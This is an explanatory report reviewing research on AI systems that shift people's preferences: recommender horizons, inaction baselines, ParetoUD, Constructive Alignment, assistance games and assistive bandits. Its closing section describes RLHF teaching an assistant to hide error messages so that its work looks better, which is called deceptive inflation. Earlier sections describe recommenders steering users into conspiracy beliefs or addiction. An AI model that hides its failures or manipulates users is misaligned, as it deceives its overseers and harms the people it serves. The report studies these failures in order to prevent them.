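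A longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence. If it takes twenty conversations to change someone's mind, a system that trains on single conversations can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to gain more reward than it gives up, as converting Bob does from the third step. Finally, some harms, such as the reader's lost trust, can show up over a longer horizon but not a short one.

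All three effects can appear in one case. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. The change takes two steps, so a system with a one-step horizon can't cause it. With a horizon of two to five steps, the system can influence the person but scores higher by doing nothing. From six to fifteen steps, influence scores higher. From sixteen onwards, the rewards have fallen so far that doing nothing is better again. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

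A designer therefore can't choose a horizon just because it removes one unwanted behaviour. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and its tests succeeded. But a horizon long enough for a system to learn to avoid clickbait may also be long enough for it to gain reward by making people addicted.

### When a one-step system isn't really myopic

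A system designed to have a short horizon may still act on a longer one. For example, a recommender measured on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's data caused by its own behaviour. It calls an incentive to cause such changes hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent. A myopic objective can hide the incentive, but a change in the learning algorithm or the way developers train the system may lead the system to act on it.

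Repeated retraining can give even a seemingly myopic system a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts a long-term result for each item, such as the total time the user will spend watching in that session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. YouTube's recommender worked roughly like this in 2016. Such a system looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time and never plans a sequence, but its developers repeatedly deploy it, collect data on how sessions turned out and retrain the predictor.

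Suppose each session lasts three steps and the first recommender normally leaves Bob alone, apart from a few random trials that supply data. If natural Bob sees a conspiracy theory at the first step, he becomes a believer, gets nothing more to watch and then recovers, for a total of −100 − 100 + 10 = −190. Leaving him alone throughout earns 30. In the data, believers respond better to another conspiracy theory than to nothing. The retrained recommender therefore leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to believers.

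This changes the value of converting him. If a random trial now shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory at the first step, the recommender follows it with two more, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The next predictor learns that this beats 30, and the recommender built on it converts Bob without needing a random trial, even though it still only picks the item with the highest prediction.

This procedure is called policy iteration. It estimates the long-run value of each action under the current policy, switches to the best action in each situation and repeats. With accurate enough estimates, it reaches the same policy as full reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a recommender's real horizon is that of the longest-term measure it optimises. They add that accurate estimates are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and real feeds filter and reorder items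 before anyone sees them. Nobody has studied how much these complications reduce the recommender's influence on users. The same argument would presumably apply to a chatbot whose developers kept retraining it on how long customers stayed subscribed.

### What doing nothing would mean

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on the inaction policy, and path-specific objectives depend on a default action that does the same job. The clickbait example shows how much rides on this choice. Suppose clickbait, and not ordinary news, counts as inaction, perhaps because the platform's old ranking always served it. The reader's natural development is then to become disillusioned after one step. The recommended policies, with the real-time reward the reader gets from each over thirty steps, are:

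| | Ordinary news counts as inaction | Clickbait counts as inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Clickbait throughout: 10 | Clickbait once, then news: 68 |
| Constrained real-time reward | News throughout: 240 | Clickbait once, then news: 68 |

(The figure of 240 also counts a change after the last step as influence.) With the worse baseline, natural shifts reward gives the reader a better feed, because a disillusioned reader judges the feed and prefers news. But constrained real-time reward now requires the system to disillusion the reader, since that would have happened anyway. The constraint makes the system reproduce a person's natural development even when that development is bad for them.

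A news feed of random posts still depends on what people have uploaded, although it seems the most neutral choice because nobody has selected the posts. If most uploads are clickbait, the "natural" reader is someone who has been shown mostly clickbait. In the 2022 simulation, random recommendations also moved users, towards the region opposite the one the unpenalised recommenders favoured, and the researchers chose to treat that movement as natural. Removing the feed altogether raises other problems, because Alice would spend the time on something else, and her friends would still pass on what the platform had shown them.

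A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a random feed. If Alice asks whether her blood pressure is dangerously high, silence or a polite refusal might frighten her. She would probably ask a search engine, her sister or another company's chatbot instead. Her natural development then depends on which she asks and how good the advice is. A designer could use an earlier version of the same chatbot as the baseline, but this would count all of that version's influence as natural.

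The designer also has to decide when the inaction begins. If it begins today, everything the system has already done to Alice counts as part of her natural self, which is how repeated planning kept Bob a conspiracy theorist. If it begins on the day she first used the system, the designer has to estimate what views she would now hold if she had never used it. That estimate gets less reliable every year, and nobody can check it.

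Carroll and colleagues still find the inaction policy useful for theoretical analysis, and recommend extra caution about influence wherever that policy is hard to define. This advice is sensible for a feed that changes people as a side effect, but less helpful for a maths tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users want to change.

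## Allowing only influence that passes a test

A tutor who had no effect on how a pupil sees maths has arguably failed, and Charlie might turn to a therapy chatbot because he is tired of how he thinks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build such systems. Some researchers therefore try to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. They check either whether every version of the person prefers the outcome or how the change came about.

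### A veto for every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with what would happen if the system did nothing. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when version θ of the person scores every step. Their first condition is:

π is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ ∈ Θ

The test requires that no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that all seven of their other objectives can lead to policies that fail it.

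Inaction always passes the test, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction. The ParetoUD objective therefore also requires a policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every version of the person and better according to at least one. It accepts any policy that meets both conditions.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can convince Taylor to pursue either career, or it can do nothing. The interaction lasts one step. The scores below are invented, but they follow the rankings in the paper.

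| | Do nothing | Convince Taylor to cook | Convince Taylor to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward according to stuck Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward according to Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Reward according to Taylor the teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, since the cook and the teacher disagree about the best policy. But all three versions think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so both careers pass the first condition. Inaction passes it too but isn't Pareto efficient, because every version prefers either career. Neither career is better than the other according to every version, so ParetoUD accepts both.

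Carroll and colleagues also write the objective as a maximisation problem. A policy gets one point for each version of the person that finds it at least as good as inaction, and one more if it is Pareto efficient. In Taylor's case, each career gets four points, while inaction gets three because it isn't Pareto efficient. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran say in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but Taylor's case is a counterexample. Inaction always meets the first condition, since it is as good as itself, but may not be Pareto efficient.

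ParetoUD doesn't need to put different selves on a common scale. Each self compares two policies using its own scores, so adding 20 points to all its scores, or multiplying them by ten, doesn't change which policy it prefers. A self therefore can't affect the result by exaggerating, although it could still lie about which policy it prefers.

The drawback is that ParetoUD can't choose between the two careers. Carroll and colleagues would break such ties arbitrarily for now, and suggest that later work could use voting rules to share the gains fairly among the versions. The choice matters to Taylor, who will probably end up happy with whichever career the system picks.

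### Why doing nothing usually wins

The test allows the system to influence Taylor because no version of Taylor wants to stay stuck. If even one version of a person considers inaction the best policy, any other policy passes only if that version rates it as equally good. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone, so he vetoes any policy that might show him one. Similarly, unhappy Derek vetoes poetry, and the disillusioned reader vetoes clickbait when ordinary news counts as inaction.

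All three vetoes seem reasonable, but a bad objection would also count as a veto. Suppose one version of Charlie endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought and would most prefer to be left alone. A therapy chatbot that challenged those patterns would fail the test, even if every other version of him were grateful for it.

Every version of the person that the system could bring about also has a veto, including versions that will probably never exist. If a maths tutor were persuasive enough to make a pupil despise school, the version of the pupil who despises school would have a veto over ordinary lessons, even if the tutor never intended to create that version. A more persuasive system can bring about more versions of a person, so it may have fewer permitted policies. That is a sensible precaution in some ways, but it is odd to give a veto to a version of the person who could exist only through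 manipulation.

The test protects the status quo, whatever it is. The trusting reader of headlines prefers clickbait to news, so if serving clickbait counts as inaction, any change from it fails the test. ParetoUD then serves clickbait throughout, although ordinary news would give the reader far more real-time reward.

Carroll and colleagues concede that the objective is conservative and that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many domains, but reply that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. This is a good answer for a feed that can show only conspiracy theories or nothing. It is less convincing for the therapy chatbot, since reluctant patients also benefit from therapy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer who wants to do more than the test allows has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable,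 and may judge wrongly.

The test can also be too permissive, as with the person who drinks enough water only once the system has made them anxious about dehydration. Their relaxed self approves of this policy. Their anxious self is miserable, but the anxiety lowers their score for the policy and for inaction equally, and they too would rather drink two units of water than one. Every version of the person therefore prefers the policy to inaction. Carroll and colleagues list it among the policies that ParetoUD can choose, and mark it as hard to assess.

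### Judging how the change came about

Frightening people into drinking water seems wrong because of the method, whatever each version of the person thinks of the result. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* focuses on the process of change. Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them seem fine and others don't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

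The second half of that conclusion needs its own defence, because even when a change is legitimate, blocking it may not be wrong. Ammann argues that blocking a legitimate change can be a moral harm. Reward lock-in would be an example if Charlie was about to question his habits of thought and the chatbot stopped him.

Ammann proposes judging a change by how self-determined the process was. Suppose Alice loses interest in salad. She might have read her blood tests, talked to a doctor and decided that she had been worrying too much. Or the assistant might have steered every conversation away from her health. She could end up in the same cognitive state either way, with the same reward function, but only the first change was clearly her own doing.

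Ammann presents the account as preliminary, and it leaves hard cases open. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, she was exercising self-determination but also restricting that of her later self, who would want a burger. The criterion is also a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold. Still, other fields manage with similar distinctions. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent in medicine, which separate a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness.

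A standard can also come from the job the system is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a therapist may challenge a patient's beliefs but may not make the patient dependent to keep earning fees. Such a rule can apply to Charlie's chatbot without anyone deciding which Charlie is the real one. The hard part is then writing the standards, especially for a general-purpose assistant, which has no established profession to copy them from.

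A designer could also ask the person which changes they would accept. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt popularized the idea of preferences about one's own preferences with the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Alice may be in a milder version of this position, craving burgers but wishing she didn't. An assistant that weakened the craving would be doing what she wishes, but one that talked her out of the wish would not.

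Adding these meta-preferences to the DR-MDP would fix the dehydration case. The relaxed version of the person values drinking the extra unit of water at 1 point a day. If they could also score living with the anxiety, for example at −2 a day, they would rate the policy worse than inaction, and it would fail the test.

Meta-preferences are a limited test, though. Many people have no opinion about becoming someone they can't yet imagine, and a pupil who finds maths pointless may not want to become a person who enjoys it. If the designer always defers to what the pupil says beforehand, the tutor again has to leave the pupil alone.

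### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into constraints on a control problem, in which a system steers something that changes over time. They start from the view that influence on preferences is natural and can't be avoided, so designers should govern it. Their model has five variables at each step t:

- x_t, the state of the world, including the person's circumstances
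- θ_t, the person's preferences
- b_t, the person's beliefs about the world
- a_t, the system's action
- m_t, the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information, frames options or asks for input

The preferences come in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. Alice might want a burger, have the goal of lowering her blood pressure, think of herself as someone who looks after her health, and value being around for her family.

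The world, the preferences and the beliefs then change together:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ∼ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Separating a_t from m_t helps establish who is responsible for a change. On a video site, the algorithm's choice of the next video belongs to a_t, while the designers' decision to play it automatically belongs to m_t.

The system tries to maximise R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory τ. Nobody can observe R*, so the system works with an estimate. Because it could raise the estimate by changing the person, Kanwal and Tran restrict the policies it may use. They call the restrictions meta-preferences, and give formulas for four:

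Inner coherence: Σ_t γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh, where s_t = (x_t, b_t)
Reflective endorsement: D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl
Bounded influence: Σ_t Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max at every step
Epistemic integrity: E[ℰ(b_{t+1})] ≤ ℰ(b_t) for each belief that shapes preferences

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. D_coh measures how strongly they disagree about what to do, and γ gives less weight to later conflict. Kanwal and Tran's example is someone who works so much to support their family that family life suffers. They would revise the practical goal until it served the deeper commitment again.

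However, the formula doesn't show which layer changed. Suppose Alice's short-term wants favour the burger with probability 0.9 and her identity favours it with probability 0.1. Measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, the disagreement is about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant soothes her until her identity favours the burger with probability 0.8, the disagreement falls to about 0.01. The constraint is now easier to satisfy, although the assistant has done what the original Alice feared.

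Reflective endorsement has a similar weakness. D_refl measures how much the person at the end, θ_T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. Contented Alice would not have preferred an alternative, and neither would influenced Bob after a month of conspiracy theories. The final reward objective also relies on the final person's judgement, but it maximises their approval, whereas here approval only makes a policy permissible.

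The other two formulas do more to prevent manipulation. Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

Here d is a measure of distance. The baseline needn't be inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using the effects of a human tutor as the baseline, which would allow much ordinary teaching.

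The details of the formula would need work. Suppose a pupil's liking for maths would stay at 0.3 under the baseline, and the system raises it permanently to 0.5. If this happens in the first week of a thirty-week course, the gap of 0.2 counts thirty times and uses 6 units of the budget B. If it happens in the last week, it uses only 0.2. The sum therefore penalises early and lasting gains, which are the ones a tutor should aim for. The limit δ_max is meant to control the speed of change, but it applies to the whole gap from the baseline at each step, so it would allow a sudden jump of size δ_max and forbid a slow change that eventually went further.

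Taking expectations first also hides changes that cancel out. If a feed pushed half its users to the political left and the other half equally far to the right, the average position wouldn't move and Δ_θ could be zero.

Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. This requirement covers only beliefs that influence preferences, and it excludes moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran report from their own earlier research that students' preferences about education rest partly on mistaken folk theories and change when someone corrects those theories.

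Suppose Alice's blood pressure is dangerously high, and soothing messages raise her confidence that it is harmless from 0.3 to 0.6. Her Brier score, the squared gap between her stated probability and the truth, rises from 0.09 to 0.36, so the messages break the rule. A policy that showed Bob false conspiracy theories until he believed them would also break it. A nudge to exercise, as in Diana's case, need not break it, so the rule can distinguish her case from Bob's, which the rewards alone could not do. But an assistant that distracted Alice from her health without changing her beliefs about it would not break the rule.

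The fifth meta-preference, empowerment under uncertainty, has no formula. The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve or widen their options, including their ability to change their mind. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect which future states they can reach. Kanwal and Tran think a suitable measure would also have to cover the person's future beliefs and preferences.

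### What a company could measure

A company knows a_t and m_t because it runs the system and designs the interface. It can observe some of x_t, but it has to infer θ_t and b_t from what people do, say and rate.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest constraint to check. A company can ask users how likely they think something is and score their answers, if somebody knows the truth. Bounded influence is also partly measurable. A company could assign users at random to the system or to the baseline, give both groups the same questionnaire and compare the averages. Researchers have run such experiments on social media. Kanwal and Tran cite one from before the 2018 US elections, in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarised and raised their reported well-being.

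To test for reflective endorsement, the company could ask people at the end, but it would first have to decide which alternatives were readily available. Inner coherence requires measuring each layer separately, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide θ into layers. Asking can also affect the answers, so a shift in the questionnaire results may come partly from the questionnaire. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two contain the same information.

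The tolerances ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max state how much change is acceptable, so no measurement can supply them. Kanwal and Tran describe them as modelling decisions that involve value judgements. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention suits limits on manipulation but not cases of addiction or violence, where leaving someone's preferences alone may do harm. They argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence.

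Because the person's preferences and beliefs are hidden, the model is in effect a POMDP. *ProgressGym* (2024) had already applied POMDPs to changing values, and aimed to build AI systems that learn and carry out the mechanisms behind moral progress. It defines each problem as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, Ω, O, U⟩. S is the set of possible states of human values, A is the set of actions the system can take, such as what it tells people, and T gives the probabilities of moving from one value state to another. The system receives only observations from Ω, such as preference ratings or replies in a conversation, and O gives their probabilities.

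The last part, U, scores a whole sequence of value states and actions by how well the system has achieved progress alignment. It has the same role as the alignment objective in a DR-MDP, so someone still has to say which changes count as progress. Because the values are hidden, the system can be unsure whether it has passed a test. If it estimates that Alice's preferences have moved by 0.1, give or take 0.2, it can't tell whether it has stayed within a limit of 0.15.

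### What the eight objectives choose

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each of their eight objectives for Bob, Derek and the reader of headlines. Bob starts natural, Derek ambitious and the reader trusting the feed. Where several policies tie, the table gives the one that seems worst. The symbols show Carroll and colleagues' own value judgements, with ✓ for a policy they approve of and ✗ for one they consider undesirable.

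| Objective | Bob and the conspiracy theories | Derek the poet | The reader of headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Always show them ✗ | Leave him alone ✓ | News until the last step, then clickbait ✓ |
| Final reward | Always show them ✗ | Encourage poetry until the last step ✗ | News ✓ |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone ✓ | Encourage poetry ✗ | Clickbait ✗ |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone ✓ | Encourage poetry ✗ | Clickbait ✗ |
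| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone ✓ | Leave him alone ✓ | News ✓ |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone ✓ | Encourage poetry ✗ | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned ✗ |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone ✓ | Leave him alone ✓ | News ✓ |

Initial reward and myopic reward get their ticks for Bob only because he starts natural.

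Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD get three ticks. Both choose inaction every time (for the reader, ordinary news counts as inaction), so a system that was permanently switched off would score just as well. Taylor's case is a better test of whether an objective can allow help. ParetoUD lets the system persuade Taylor to take up either career, whereas constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor stuck if a change after the last step counts as influence.

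## Holding the goal fixed while the person learns

The objectives so far treat natural Bob and influenced Bob as wanting different things. But perhaps Bob has wanted the same thing all along and has only changed his mind about the facts. Suppose he wants to hear about real conspiracies and hates being told about fake ones:

| | If the theories are true | If the theories are false |
|---|---|---|
| System shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −100 |
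| System does nothing | −100 | 10 |

Natural Bob is sure the theories are false, and influenced Bob is sure they are true. Each therefore scores the two actions as he did before, but both sets of scores now come from a single reward function. If the theories are false, the system should leave Bob alone, and nobody has to choose between the two versions of him.

Researchers who study assistance and teaching often model a person's goal as constant and their knowledge, beliefs, skill or attention as changing. The hard part is then working out what the person knows or can do.

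This approach doesn't suit every case. It requires somebody to know whether the theories are true, which is harder with politics than with blood tests. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, but no fact about the world would obviously settle whether the trainer should nudge her, because she may know everything about exercise and still want to stay on the couch when she is tired.

### When the person already knows the goal

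The best-known model with a fixed goal comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, is a game between a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward. At first, only the person knows what that reward depends on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) writes the game as

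⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ discounts later rewards. Here, Θ is the set of possible goals. Papers on CIRL write the goal as θ, but this report uses g to avoid confusion with the cognitive state. The reward is r(s, a_H, a_R; g). P₀ gives the probabilities of each starting state and goal, and T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) changes only the world, so g stays the same throughout.

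The person has a reason to teach the assistant what she prefers. Suppose the assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer vegetables or meat. She orders tonight's dinner, and the assistant chooses the next ten. Lasagne is worth 5 to her tonight, more than any other dish, but people with either taste would order it. A salad is worth 4, and only someone who prefers vegetables would order one. Each later dinner is worth 5 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't.

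Lasagne tonight: 5 + (10 × 2.5) = 30
Salad tonight: 4 + (10 × 5) = 54

Alice should order the lasagne if she is alone, but the salad if the assistant is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaviour optimal in isolation is suboptimal in CIRL. The salad is informative only because the assistant knows that a meat lover wouldn't order it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the more general point that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

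The robot can't gain by changing Alice's goal, because nothing in the game can change it. If her tastes change in reality, the robot may be slow to detect this because it treats her new choices as noise, as does a reward model fitted to old and new comparisons together.

Most later work on assistance games has focused on making them easier to solve. A CIRL game can be turned into a POMDP, but each of its actions has to specify what the person would do for every possible goal. With three actions and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant, including the goal. Earlier experiments had at most about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment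 with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

Most models still assume that people know what they want. *AssistanceZero* does so by making the person's policy depend on the true reward parameters, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the same assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) goes a little further. The person and the assistant both learn their policies over many rounds, and the person's private state can differ from round to round. But the person still knows that state and the assistant doesn't, so the person is learning how to work with the assistant rather than what they like.

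### When the person is still finding out

People often have to try something to know whether they like it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone in this position. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of N arms, each with its own fixed distribution of rewards that the player doesn't know.

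Suppose Alice has moved to a new city, and her assistant orders dinner from one of several restaurants every night. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice suggests a restaurant, based on the meals she has had so far.
2. The assistant sees her suggestion and orders from that restaurant or another one.
3. Alice eats the meal and finds out how good it was. The assistant doesn't.

The team tries to minimise regret, which is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ_{a_t} is the average for the arm chosen at time t, then

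Regret = Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t})

If Alice already knows the restaurants, helping her is easy. Suppose the Thai place serves a good meal 70% of the time and the pizzeria 50%, and she suggests the Thai place on a random 80% of nights. The assistant can order from whichever restaurant she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues' upper limit on the expected regret is then 0.2 / (√0.8 − √0.2)², or one good meal, however long this continues. But in an ordinary bandit problem, regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

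The same assistant can fail badly if Alice is still learning. Say she knows that her usual restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time. A new one would manage 80%, but she has never tried it. She is a greedy learner, meaning she always suggests the place with the best average so far. On the first night she tries the new restaurant, and the meal is bad, which happens with probability 0.2. Its average is now 0, so she suggests the usual place on the second night. She suggests it again on the third, even if the assistant ordered from the new restaurant on the second night and the meal was good, because one good meal out of two is still below 60%. The usual place now has the most suggestions, so the assistant always orders from it after that. Alice gets no more evidence about the new restaurant, and the team loses an average of 0.2 good meals every night.

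An assistant can avoid this by exploring on Alice's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero in the long run if the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each arm, and these become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, it chooses the person's most frequent suggestion. As a result, Alice's averages and suggestions eventually become accurate.

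This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, suggesting the same restaurant again after a good meal and a different one at random after a bad meal. Alone, this person never settles on one restaurant. With two restaurants that serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, they continue to spend a quarter of their nights at the worse one indefinitely. But the assistant can infer from their suggestions exactly how each meal went. It can therefore record every result and use the best known bandit strategy, so the team does as well as an ideal player who sees every reward.

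This is why someone who chooses better alone can be harder to help. After twenty good meals at one restaurant, a sensible person ignores a single bad one and suggests the same place again. That is the right decision, but it hides the bad meal from the assistant. Chan and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for good assistance. If the robot chooses a wrong arm at time t with probability at most f(t), then

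information in the person's suggestions about the best arm ≥ (1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1 bits

With 16 restaurants and an error rate of at most 10%, Alice's suggestions must carry at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits of information about which restaurant is best. If they carry less, the assistant cannot achieve that error rate with any inference method.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, using four arms and fifty rounds. They trained a neural network to help each kind of learner, and another to help a person who already knows the best arm but occasionally slips. The table shows how much assistance raised or lowered the simulated people's total reward.

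| The person's strategy | Robot assumes the correct strategy | Robot assumes the person already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (choose each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible limit (favour arms that might turn out well, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
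| Gittins index (close to the best possible strategy alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most. With help, its regret was only 3.5 units of reward, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Across a wider set of strategies, those with more informative early choices tended to have lower regret under assistance (a correlation of −0.82). Part of the pattern arises because good players have less room to improve. The loss for the Gittins strategy comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided it by copying the person's suggestions.

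The second column matters more for alignment. Treating a learner as an expert who makes random errors left four of the five learners worse off than they were with no help. But a rough model of learning may be enough, because the robot trained for the first strategy in the table also helped learners who used the next three.

These simulated people follow simple formulas. Chan later wrote, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, that the paper's main result was the failure of the robot that ignores the person's learning. He worried that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and said that real human data would have made the paper much stronger. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used real people and found that working with a slightly better agent could greatly improve a person's performance, while working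 with an equally good one could make it much worse. An agent's suggestions evidently affect people in ways that Chan and colleagues' formulas leave out.

A later variant, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), adds people who avoid risk and lets the robot observe which class of reward each arm produces. The robot then has to learn how much the person values each class.

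All of these models assume that each arm's value to the person stays the same. In the Overcooked kitchen, carrying onions makes the player like onions more. A bandit model would instead treat the player as having liked onions all along and only finding out by carrying them. That description is more comfortable, because a robot that blocked the plates would then be helping the player discover a preference they already had. The player's behaviour could look much the same in both cases, so data might not distinguish the two descriptions.

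### Feedback from people who can't see everything

People who give feedback can also have the right goal and the wrong beliefs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF when the AI system sees everything that happens but the human evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence of events s that could have produced them. If G(s) is the total reward the evaluator would give to s after seeing everything, the score they actually give is

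G_obs = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

The evaluator then compares two outcomes by the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected scores in place of the true ones.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the evaluator sees a log with no errors, they think there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure.

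Visible error: −5
Clean log: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2

The evaluator prefers the clean log about 98% of the time, although hiding the error is worse by their own standards. RLHF would therefore teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system makes its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the system accepts a worse outcome to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if the observations are a fixed function of what happened, any suboptimal policy that RLHF produces from such feedback does at least one of these things.

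Both problems come from treating the score as a judgement of what really happened. If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could work backwards. They would know that the clean log's score of −1.2 was an average:

−1.2 = 0.8 × G(did nothing) + 0.2 × G(hid the error)

The true values, 0 and −6, fit this equation, but so does −1.2 for both, which would still make hiding an error better than showing it. The developers need other feedback to tell these solutions apart, such as the evaluator's opinion of a log that plainly shows nothing happened. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that remains after all possible feedback. In some of their cases it disappears, and in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies. In small experiments, modelling what the evaluator couldn't see improved the results.

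Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with features, which are general properties of what happened. Let λ_ω be how strongly feature ω is really present, ε_ω how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_ω how much they value it. Then

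True value: G = Σ_ω λ_ω R_ω
Score given: G_obs = Σ_ω ε_ω R_ω

They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. Suppose the two features are grasping the ball and moving smoothly. One video shows a jerky grasp, which the evaluator sees correctly and scores 8. Another shows a smooth movement that misses the ball, which the evaluator mistakes for a smooth grasp and scores 10.

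If developers know what the evaluator believed, they can subtract the first score from the second and conclude that smoothness is worth 2 and grasping is worth 8. The second video has only smoothness, so its true value is 2, but ordinary RLHF would have trained the robot to copy it.

The subtraction works because the evaluator believed that different videos showed different combinations of features. If the evaluator had thought every video showed a smooth grasp, the developers would know only that the two features are worth 10 together. Lang and Forré call a model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true values. This holds when developers can reconstruct the real features of every outcome by adding, subtracting and rescaling the features the evaluator believed were present.

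But developers are unlikely to know an evaluator's exact list of features. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of true values and scores that the exact model could. They suggest building one from a large AI model, because its internal concepts might translate into human ones. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical.

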